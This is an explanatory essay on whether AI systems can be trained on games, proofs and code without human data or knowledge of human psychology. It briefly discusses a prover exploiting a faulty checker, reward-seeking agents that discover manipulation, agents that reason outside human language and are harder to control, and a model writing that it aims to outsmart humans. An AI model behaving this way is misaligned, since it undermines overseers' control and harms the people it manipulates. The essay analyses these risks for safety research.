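Go, chess, Stratego and one-on-one StarCraft are all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues noted that their approach fits such games most directly when nothing is hidden from either player. The mathematics of two-player zero-sum games shows why a program can do well in them without knowing its opponent.

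Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. Strategies may include random choices. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if each player has finitely many options,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows the strategy and responds perfectly. The right side is the least the second player can hold the first player to. Since the two are equal, each player has an equilibrium strategy that secures this amount against any opponent, including one who plays badly.

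A poker program can learn how often to bluff by playing itself, without learning any human psychology. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two thirds of the time, for an average of zero. Calling and folding are then equally good, so the bettor's average winnings do not depend on whether the opponent is timid or reckless.

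In practice, self-play only approximates an equilibrium. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played Go poorly by ordinary standards, and people could learn its strategy and use it themselves. The guarantee holds for the equilibrium strategy, and a program can be superhuman against normal opponents while its play is still some way from that strategy.

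Cooperation has no such guarantee even in theory. Suppose a driverless bus has a front and a rear door but can open only one of them for boarding. Everyone scores 1 if the bus opens the door where the passengers are waiting, and 0 otherwise. Self-play between a simulated bus and simulated passengers might settle on either door, and both give a perfect score. But a bus that has settled on the front door would average only 0.1 in a town where 90% of passengers wait at the rear. The bus made no mistake in training, but it lacked information about where passengers in that town wait, which more self-play would not provide.

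Even two runs of the same program can develop incompatible conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents that played almost perfectly with their training partners often did badly with agents from a separate run, because each pair had invented its own code for the hints.

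### Diplomacy

In games with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it, because the others may play a different equilibrium or team up against that player. Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker by self-play, still beat professionals in 2019, but poker gives players little chance to cooperate.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army can seldom advance without support from another, so players need allies, but only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must show their intentions through their moves.

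In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, it played well among copies of itself, but its play was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. A single agent of either type did badly among six of the other. The researchers took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in games with people.

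Their next agents, named Diplodocus, combined self-play with a human model trained on recorded games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), each agent looks for a strategy π that maximises

u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u is the expected score, τ is the human model's prediction, and KL measures how far π departs from τ. If λ is very large, the agent imitates people, and if λ is zero, it ignores τ. An intermediate value lets it look for better moves while staying near conventions that other players would recognise. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third.

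The human games therefore served a different purpose than in StarCraft. Besides helping the agent find good moves, they showed which of several workable ways of playing the human players were likely to use. Cicero, a 2022 agent from Meta for the full game with negotiation, needed still more human data, because agents that developed their own language through self-play would have had no reason to arrive at English. It learned to talk from about 13 million messages that people had sent during games, and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games.

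### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) measured how much missing conventions hurt performance in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks who share one score work in a cramped kitchen, putting onions in a pot, waiting for the soup, then plating and serving it.

Researchers trained some agents by self-play and others to cooperate with a human model, built by imitating recordings of people playing together. They paired the agents with a separate human model and with real people in five kitchen layouts. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but they did much worse with the human model than the agents trained for human partners. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. An agent that acts as if its partner will play the way it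 does can end up blocking a corridor while it waits for the partner to step aside.

Two years later, a DeepMind team found a remedy that didn't need human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran self-play many times from different random starting weights, which produced agents with different habits. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them partners with a range of skill levels. They then trained one new agent to score well with all of these partners.

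The new agent could not rely on any one convention, so it had to adapt to its partner. When paired with people, it scored higher than both agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents trained with a model of human behavior. People also said they preferred working with it.

This weakens the claim that cooperation requires human data, at least for a cooking game. The game has only a few possible conventions, and a varied population of artificial partners can cover most of them. The players also share one goal, which the developers wrote into the score. An AI system planning a council's bus routes would have a harder task, because no population of artificial partners would invent the town's language or its residents' reasons for opposing a route.

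The result is less reassuring for keeping a system ignorant of people. Some of an agent's skill at adapting to unfamiliar partners will transfer to human partners, as it did here. Training against varied partners seems a good way to produce the general reasoning about agents that worried Garrabrant, although adapting to a cook's movements is still far from predicting what would persuade someone.

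### The attempt at a superlearner

DeepMind's self-play programs needed a simulator. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, acknowledged that such agents never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. Developers turned instead to human text, because it covers a huge range of tasks. Silver and Sutton think this limits AI to what people already know, and they want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning has already extended to formal proofs, where a proof checker replaces the rules of the game, and to programming tasks that a computer can check.

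Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue the idea. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). It plans to build a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through experience, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation."

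No published experiment yet shows how far this can go. In June 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable Intelligence as a company with "grand ambitions and no product". In September the company hired six people whom it calls cofounders. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of them had worked on AlphaStar, so they have direct experience of a case where self-play alone fell short.

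Even if the plan succeeds, the resulting system would not necessarily know little about people. Silver and Sutton want to avoid depending on human data, which is a different aim from avoiding knowledge of humans. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of its experience. The rewards they suggest taking from the world include energy consumption and the strength of a material, but also sales, profit and likes. An agent rewarded for a material's strength can remain ignorant of people, but one rewarded for likes has to learn what people like, and it could discover manipulative methods by trial and error without ever reading about them.

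Silver and Sutton address safety mainly through the reward. A second network would combine signals from the environment to suit the user's request. For example, a request to get fitter might become a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they are, so that developers could correct a faulty reward. This keeps people in control of the goal, but it also trains the system on their approval, which is the danger Kumar and Garrabrant described.

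The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that the two researchers accept that such agents could be harder to control. They suggest that an agent in constant contact with the world could notice unintended consequences and adjust. They also suggest that slow real-world processes, such as medical studies, would limit the pace of progress. They expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which is the risk Garrabrant saw in letting a system discover for itself how to reason.

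## Theorem proving

Reinforcement learning works in formal mathematics, as it does in board games, because a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols, and other mathematicians judge whether they are correct. A formal proof instead spells out every step in a programming language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. A system can therefore learn from proofs it found itself, without a human judge.

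### How a proof checker supplies reward

Suppose a system has to prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. The definition of addition gives it two facts: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The system reads the goal and proposes a step, which Lean calls a tactic. If it proposes induction, Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first fact. The second is that if 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The second fact turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, and the assumption turns that into k + 1. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. If the system had tried to swap 0 and n at the start, Lean would have rejected the step, because the rule that order makes no difference in addition is not one of the two facts.

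*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system that learns this way. Its network reads the open goals, proposes tactics and estimates how far away the end of the proof is. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's explores the most promising tactics. The search has no opponent, but it has to finish every branch of the proof. The reward is −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof, so a proof whose longest branch takes three steps gets −3. The network trains on the proofs it has found and tries again.

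The checker can have faults. Kripner and Straka found that the software connecting their network to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every result as standalone Lean code. A system rewarded by a faulty checker could learn to exploit the fault, and so learn something about its overseer.

A Go program that plays itself always meets an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as it improves. A theorem prover has no such opponent, so it needs a supply of problems that are neither trivial nor far too hard. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* proposed using collections of problem statements of varying difficulty, without their proofs. Later systems get their problems from very different sources.

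### Starting from axioms

Minimo generates its own problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave it only the axioms (the starting definitions and rules) of one field at a time: arithmetic, propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), or group theory, which studies operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. Minimo's network starts with random weights and is tiny by current standards, with about 8.45 million of them.

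In each round the network writes 200 conjectures. A filter allows only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, so even a random network writes well-formed statements, although many are false or trivial. The program then searches for a proof of each conjecture. Only 10–20% of these searches succeed at first, but a failed search can still prove other statements. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which the program records as a proof of that statement. The program labels the hardest tenth of the proved statements "hard" and trains the network on everything it has collected, so that in the next round it can prompt the network for hard conjectures.

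After five rounds, which took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor, Minimo could prove harder statements in all three fields. The longest proofs it found in group theory grew from four steps to nine. It also got better at proving human-chosen theorems from a logic textbook and the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial, although none of these were in its training. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

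These are still beginners' exercises. Minimo's conjectures became harder mostly by getting longer, as it added redundant terms to simple statements. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library, which prevents it from creating new definitions or reusing theorems it has proved as lemmas in later proofs.

Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Suppose a theorem uses one lemma twice, that lemma uses another lemma twice, and so on for 20 levels. With lemmas, this takes 21 short proofs. Without them, the argument at the bottom has to appear about a million (2²⁰) times. A system that cannot build a library of lemmas will therefore run out of computing power long before it reaches research mathematics, however well it searches.

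### Machine-made geometry problems

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry shows how far a system can get without human examples when people have written good rules for the field. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues trained its language model from scratch on computer-generated theorems and proofs. The model works with a symbolic engine, a program that applies a fixed list of geometric rules to a diagram until no new facts follow.

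The engine also produces the training data. It starts from a random diagram, derives every fact it can, and traces each fact back to the points and steps needed to prove it. Some proofs need a point that the theorem does not mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to mark the midpoint M of BC. The triangles ABM and ACM then have three matching sides, so their angles match. The engine cannot add such points, so the language model learns to suggest them. According to Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*, DeepMind generated 100 million proofs, almost 10 million of which needed extra points.

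The test was a set of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. The engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model, about as many as an average gold medallist. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor system that learned from about 300 million generated theorems. The successor solved 42 of 50 problems from the 2000–2024 competitions, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

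Chervonyi and colleagues also tested whether human text helps. They trained some models from scratch on generated geometry, and fine-tuned others that had already learned from mathematical text in ordinary language. The two kinds learned slightly different skills, and together they solved more problems. Human text therefore helped, but a model could learn to suggest useful points without it. Human problems may not be essential either. The data for a rival system, TongGeometry, was generated using diagrams from existing problems as a guide, while Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately avoided such diagrams for AlphaGeometry2. Both systems solved all 30 problems in the original test set, so those scores can't show whether either approach is better.

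People still contributed a lot through the engine by choosing its rules and designing the formal language for stating problems. The original language could express only 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and an extended version could express 88%. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve require advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its developers had not built into the engine.

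### Learning from a million human problems

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, works in Lean, so it is not confined to one field. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with the AlphaZero learning algorithm. People wrote its problems, and a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about one million of them from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced about 80 million formal statements, and that the original problems ranged from middle school exercises to olympiad problems.

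AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. It searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement and trained on each success. The method tolerates bad translations because AlphaProof can still prove or disprove a statement that Gemini has garbled, and learn from the result. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that, for the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further while working on the answer. It generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from those it can solve.

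At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and its library, Mathlib. According to Kripner and Straka, Mathlib contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs, nearly all of which people wrote for their own purposes. Mathlib gives a prover a stock of lemmas, which Minimo lacks.

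NanoProof is a small imitation of AlphaProof. Its developers, Kripner and Straka, published all their training data. They trained the network first on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 problems that software had translated into Lean. They consider the early stages necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself, but they lacked the computing power to test this by leaving a stage out. Adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from public repositories brought no improvement.

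Minimo managed without these stages because its environment lists every permitted step, so the network only has to choose among them. That works for a handful of axioms but becomes very slow with a large library. Human proofs may therefore be helping AlphaProof and NanoProof mainly with the practical problem of writing a sensible line of Lean. If so, a developer might be able to replace those proofs with something that contains no human material.

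### Does more human material mean greater reach?

| System | Human material | Machine-made material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Axioms of three fields | 200 conjectures a round, plus statements proved during failed searches | Simple textbook theorems |
| AlphaGeometry | Geometric rules and a formal language | 100 million theorems with proofs | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems |
| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens of text, 258,000 proof steps, 97,000 problems | Translations into Lean, its own proofs | 50.8% of a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems |
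| AlphaProof | Pretraining data, Mathlib, one million problems | 80 million translations, its own proofs, variants of hard problems | Three of five olympiad problems outside geometry |

The systems that used more human material cover more of mathematics, but they also differ in computing power, network size and the kind of mathematics they attempt. NanoProof used the same kinds of human material as AlphaProof with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and it cannot solve IMO problems. Minimo's weak results could likewise be due to its tiny network and short training, as well as its lack of a library. These results don't show how Minimo would perform with AlphaProof's computing power and the ability to save lemmas.

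Within a single field, systems trained on more human material do not always perform better. AlphaGeometry came close to gold-medal level in Euclidean geometry without training on any human problems, while AlphaProof, trained on a million, solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. Euclidean geometry is unusual because a large share of the questions people ask about it can be settled with a short list of rules. Human material seems to matter more for covering a broad range of mathematics, where no such list exists.

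Provers built on large language models now far outperform NanoProof. Kripner and Straka report that one of them, Seed-Prover, solves 99.6% of the same benchmark. They leave open whether small specialised provers could compete with large general models given equal computing power. They note that for one group of stronger provers, pretraining the underlying language model alone takes about a thousand times as much computing as the whole of NanoProof.

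### General models in 2026

The strongest mathematical results now come from general models. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the IMO. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs in prose, without tools. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and extra computation while answering, rather than any "narrow, task-specific methodology".

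By August 2026, OpenAI's models were settling research questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. They include the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Each of the ten problems had been open for at least a decade, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean, which confirmed the results. AlphaProof, by contrast, relies on Lean at every step of its search.

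On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Only some of the results have formal proofs.

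OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trains these models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* gives some details about an earlier one, which its researchers tried on First Proof, a set of research problems posed as a test for AI. The OpenAI researcher James R. Lee said that a primary focus of the training was rigour, so that the model could think for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions. The model solved two of the problems early on and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Lee's account leaves out what data the model learned from and who or what graded its reasoning.

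A language model that reads problems and writes papers in English has almost certainly learned from a great deal of human text. The October manuscripts are therefore no evidence of what such a system could do without that text. The first AlphaGo also learned from human games, but DeepMind later showed with AlphaGo Zero that they were unnecessary. No one has run a comparable experiment in mathematics, which would involve training two provers with equally large budgets and giving only one of them human text. Go may also be a poor guide to mathematics, because its rules fix the goal and the pieces, while mathematicians keep adding new concepts and questions.

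### Which human content does the work

Of the things a prover can get from people, problems seem the easiest to replace. AlphaGeometry generated its own, and the exercises Minimo invented made it better at human-written ones. But nothing in particular leads a system that invents problems to the ones people care about. OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, so it didn't have to judge what was worth proving.

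Definitions and lemmas are harder to do without. Asking whether non-sofic groups exist requires the concept of a sofic group, which the axioms of group theory do not single out. A system could in principle discover useful definitions by finding which ones shorten its proofs, but Minimo could not do this, and the other provers used definitions written by people. A developer could also supply definitions in a formal library, without the textbooks, lectures and forum discussions that explain them.

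Human proofs also show styles of argument, such as when to try induction or how to reduce a problem to an easier one. Search can rediscover at least some of these, since Minimo learned to choose the right variable for induction. IMO medallists who examined AlphaGeometry2's solutions saw superhuman creativity in many of them, which suggests that a prover can succeed without imitating human style.

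None of this content is about psychology. A library of definitions reveals something about its authors, such as which questions interest them, but a lemma about prime numbers is equally useful to a system that knows nothing about people. But a system that understands ordinary language can take on problems that nobody has formalised, and models usually learn that language from text full of information about people. A prover could determine whether 40 buses are enough to serve every stop in a city every ten minutes, but only after somebody had expressed the streets, buses and waiting times in Lean. AlphaGeometry2's developers used Gemini for this kind of translation, and it succeeded with 33 of 44 olympiad problems. Only the translator needs to understand human language, so a developer could keep it separate from the prover.

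If people, or models that imitate them, grade prose proofs during training, the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant raised about approval returns. A proof checker's reward doesn't depend on human tastes that the system could learn, so a developer who wants a mathematically capable system that knows little about people has good reason to use only that reward. The evidence from AlphaGeometry and NanoProof suggests that such a system could learn from generated proofs or from mathematical text alone. It is unknown how much of their ability the general models would keep under the same restriction.

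## Code and program-generated training data

A computer can run a program and check the result, much as it can check a proof. But people write most programs for other people to use, and they leave notes for each other in the code. Training a model only on code therefore excludes much of what the web contains about people, but far from all of it. Data generated by simple programs, such as strings of brackets, contains almost nothing about people, and recent experiments have measured how much human text it can replace.

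### What a short function reveals

This invented Python function calculates a bus fare:

```python
def bus_fare(age, minutes_since_last_trip):
    if age > 120:
        raise ValueError("Please enter your age, not your year of birth")
    if age < 5 or age >= 66:
        return 0.00
    # Official limit is 60, but drivers got the blame when buses ran late
    if minutes_since_last_trip <= 75:
        return 0.00
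    return 2.40
```

The names show that passengers pay to travel and that the price can depend on age. The free fares for small children and older people reflect what this society considers fair. The error message shows that people misread forms and that programmers are polite to them. The comment reveals the most about psychology. It shows that passengers blame the driver for delays that are not the driver's fault, and that the operator would rather bend a rule than have the argument.

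A developer could replace every name with a single letter and delete the comment and the message. The numbers 5, 66 and 120 would remain, and a model trained on thousands of such programs might learn that some common quantity rarely exceeds 120, but it could not learn from them that the quantity is a human age. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, automatically discards comments but keeps error messages, because the program has to be able to display them.

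Comments can teach a model a good deal of English. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) compares several code models, two of which, PolyCoder and CodeParrot, started from random weights and trained only on code. It lists "comments in the code" as the source of their natural-language knowledge.

### What code corpora contain besides code

Most collections of code also include a lot of ordinary writing. *StarCoder* (2023) describes the training data for the first large model from BigCode, an open research collaboration. Markdown, a format mostly used for instructions and project descriptions, makes up 9.8% of that data by volume. Another 7.1% comes from about 30.9 million GitHub issues, which are discussions of faults and requests on the site where many programmers share their work. The developers treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, so they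 kept discussions between two or more people and dropped some of the monologues.

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe the successor, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the industry standard. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on 913 billion different tokens from these sources:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | What it contains about people |
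|---|---|---|
| Source files, including project descriptions | 775.5 | Names, comments, messages, instructions |
| Notebooks that mix code and explanation | 32.7 | Explanations for a reader |
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | Whatever the papers study |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | Reviewers' objections and approvals |
| Web pages about mathematics | 14.4 | Teaching and discussion |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | Complaints, requests and arguments |
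| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | Questions, answers and votes |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 | Biography, history, psychology |
| Documentation, exercises and compiled code | 13.4 | Instructions, including 3,541 programming books |

About 15% of the tokens come from outside the source files. Pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow, where programmers talk to each other, together supply 41 billion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Wikipedia. However, pull requests also contain a lot of code.

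Some of this material directly shows what people approve of. A pull request proposes a change to a program, and other programmers usually comment on it before accepting it. StarCoder2 learned from the proposal, the reviewers' comments, the revisions and the final decision, in that order. Each Stack Overflow answer in the training data includes its vote count and, where applicable, a note that the person who asked the question chose it. Learning to predict this text trains a model to predict people's judgments of technical work. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about this kind of human model, and it comes from data that many people would describe as code.

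BigCode removed personal details from its training data. For the first StarCoder, 1,399 paid annotators marked 22,950 names, email addresses, passwords and similar items in 12,000 short pieces of code, and the developers used these annotations to train a detector. More than half of the pieces came from files that seemed likely to contain such items, so typical code has fewer. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues also replaced participants' usernames in discussions with numbered labels, so the discussions still showed who was replying to whom. Removing these details protects individuals, but it removes none of the information about human psychology.

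A stricter developer could drop the discussions, papers and encyclopedia articles and keep only the programs. StarCoder2's developers did part of this for their smallest model, leaving out Wikipedia, the scientific papers and the mathematical web pages because they expected a small model to do better with less varied data. The model matched or beat the first StarCoder's base model, which was five times its size, on most tests. But it still learned from pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow, and it was trained on a larger collection of code than its predecessor.

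### Whether a code model needs text first

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built Codex by training versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model trained on ordinary text, on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, because their test describes each programming problem in English. To their surprise, models that started from GPT-3 were no better than models that started from scratch. They suggested that this was because the Python dataset was so large.

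Starting from GPT-3 made training faster, so Chen and colleagues did so in all their later experiments. In their best-known result, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. That Codex model had therefore already been trained on general text. Still, the comparison with models trained from scratch suggests that the names and comments in a large body of Python contain enough English for a model to learn to understand a request such as "return the list with every element increased by 1".

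*Code Llama* (2023) reports a bigger advantage from training on text first. Its developers took Llama 2, which had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. They also trained a model with the same architecture from random weights on the same 500 billion tokens. That model finished with the loss (the error in predicting the next token) that the Llama 2 model had reached about halfway through.

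Counting Llama 2's original training, the text-trained model needed about 2.26 trillion tokens to reach that loss, while the model trained from scratch needed 500 billion. A developer who already has a text model saves a lot of work by starting from it, which is why almost everyone does. A developer who wants a code model that knows little about people would give up something by starting from scratch, but the sacrifice looks small enough to accept. Neither comparison tests long or vaguely described projects, where understanding the customer matters more.

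Later researchers mostly asked instead whether adding code improves a general language model. Petty (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, varied the share of code while holding either the total amount of data or the amount of text constant. More code helped with mathematics and tasks with structured output, but it could hurt performance on grammar and world knowledge. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that Python could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on natural-language tasks. The best share of code for natural-language reasoning seems to be smaller, at 15–25% according to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025). Code can also help during fine-tuning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 base models and found that code or an equal mix of code and text gave the best result on 64% of natural-language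 tasks.

Replacing text with code may not reduce what a model knows about people. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine training mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with about a billion weights, those trained on more code tended to score much lower on a test of physical common sense (a correlation of −0.94) but somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). With only nine mixtures, the second correlation could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign that more code lowered social reasoning scores, presumably because at least half of each mixture was still text.

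### Reinforcement learning without human solutions

Two systems from 2025 with names that recall AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, without imitating human solutions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, both started from models that had already learned from human text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

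(reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in those four. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

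DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It scored 86.7% when it answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check them, although this stage of training gave it no worked solutions to copy.

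People wrote most of the questions that DeepSeek lists for its reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. These include 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 that involve fixing real bugs reported on GitHub, and 22,000 on science. Another 15,000 are logic puzzles, which are partly computer-generated.

The starting model had also been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematical and programming reasoning, and that it enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This matters because of how answers are scored. If a model has a 15.6% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of its 16 answers will be right 93% of the time. A model with random weights would produce gibberish, so nearly every reward would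 be zero.

DeepSeek then added example conversations and rewards based on human preferences to produce a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored almost the same on the mathematics contest, at 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers are preferred to those of a reference model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. A developer can therefore get most of the mathematical skill from checkable rewards without training the model to please readers. However, R1-Zero still has knowledge of people, and some of its low AlpacaEval score probably comes from mixing English and Chinese in the same answer.

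The second system also does without human questions. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a single model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both steps. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item of the result, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. The model may have to:

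- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that produces the output, for which [1, 2, 9] would also be correct;
- write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

The interpreter accepts a new task only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same result when run twice. The model then tries to solve the task several times. The reward for inventing the task is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. If the model solves a task one time in four, for example, the reward is 0.75. This keeps the tasks difficult but within reach, as self-play does in Go. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

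The method raised the average score of a code-specialised version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. The combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. The model received no mathematics problems at this stage, so its improvement in mathematics came from practising on programs.

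The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Among the Qwen code models, Zhao and colleagues measured combined gains of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, which started much lower, gained only 3.2. One would expect this pattern if the method mainly develops abilities acquired in pretraining. The model also generates its tasks in a programming language it learned from people, so its programs can carry over human habits and topics.

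One incident shows that knowledge of people survives training of this kind. While working on a programming task, the Llama version wrote that its aim was to outsmart various "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for more research on safety. This one odd passage is weak evidence of any real aim, but the model's knowledge of humans did not come from the code interpreter.

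### Brackets, grids and sorted lists

Both systems leave pretraining as it is. A separate line of research tries to replace part of pretraining with data that has no human author, which a simple program can generate in unlimited amounts. The usual method is "pre-pretraining", in which a model with random weights learns to predict the generated data before it goes through ordinary pretraining. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) used this method to study how people might learn language. It taught a model one artificial pattern before training it on English, Japanese or Basque, and measured which patterns made those languages easier to learn.

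*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets as training data. In "([{}])", the brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened. Sentences often have a similar structure. In "the bus that the drivers wanted runs again", the reader has to remember "the bus" until reaching "runs". In the most useful strings, pairs can also cross, as in "([{])}", so the model has to track every open bracket separately.

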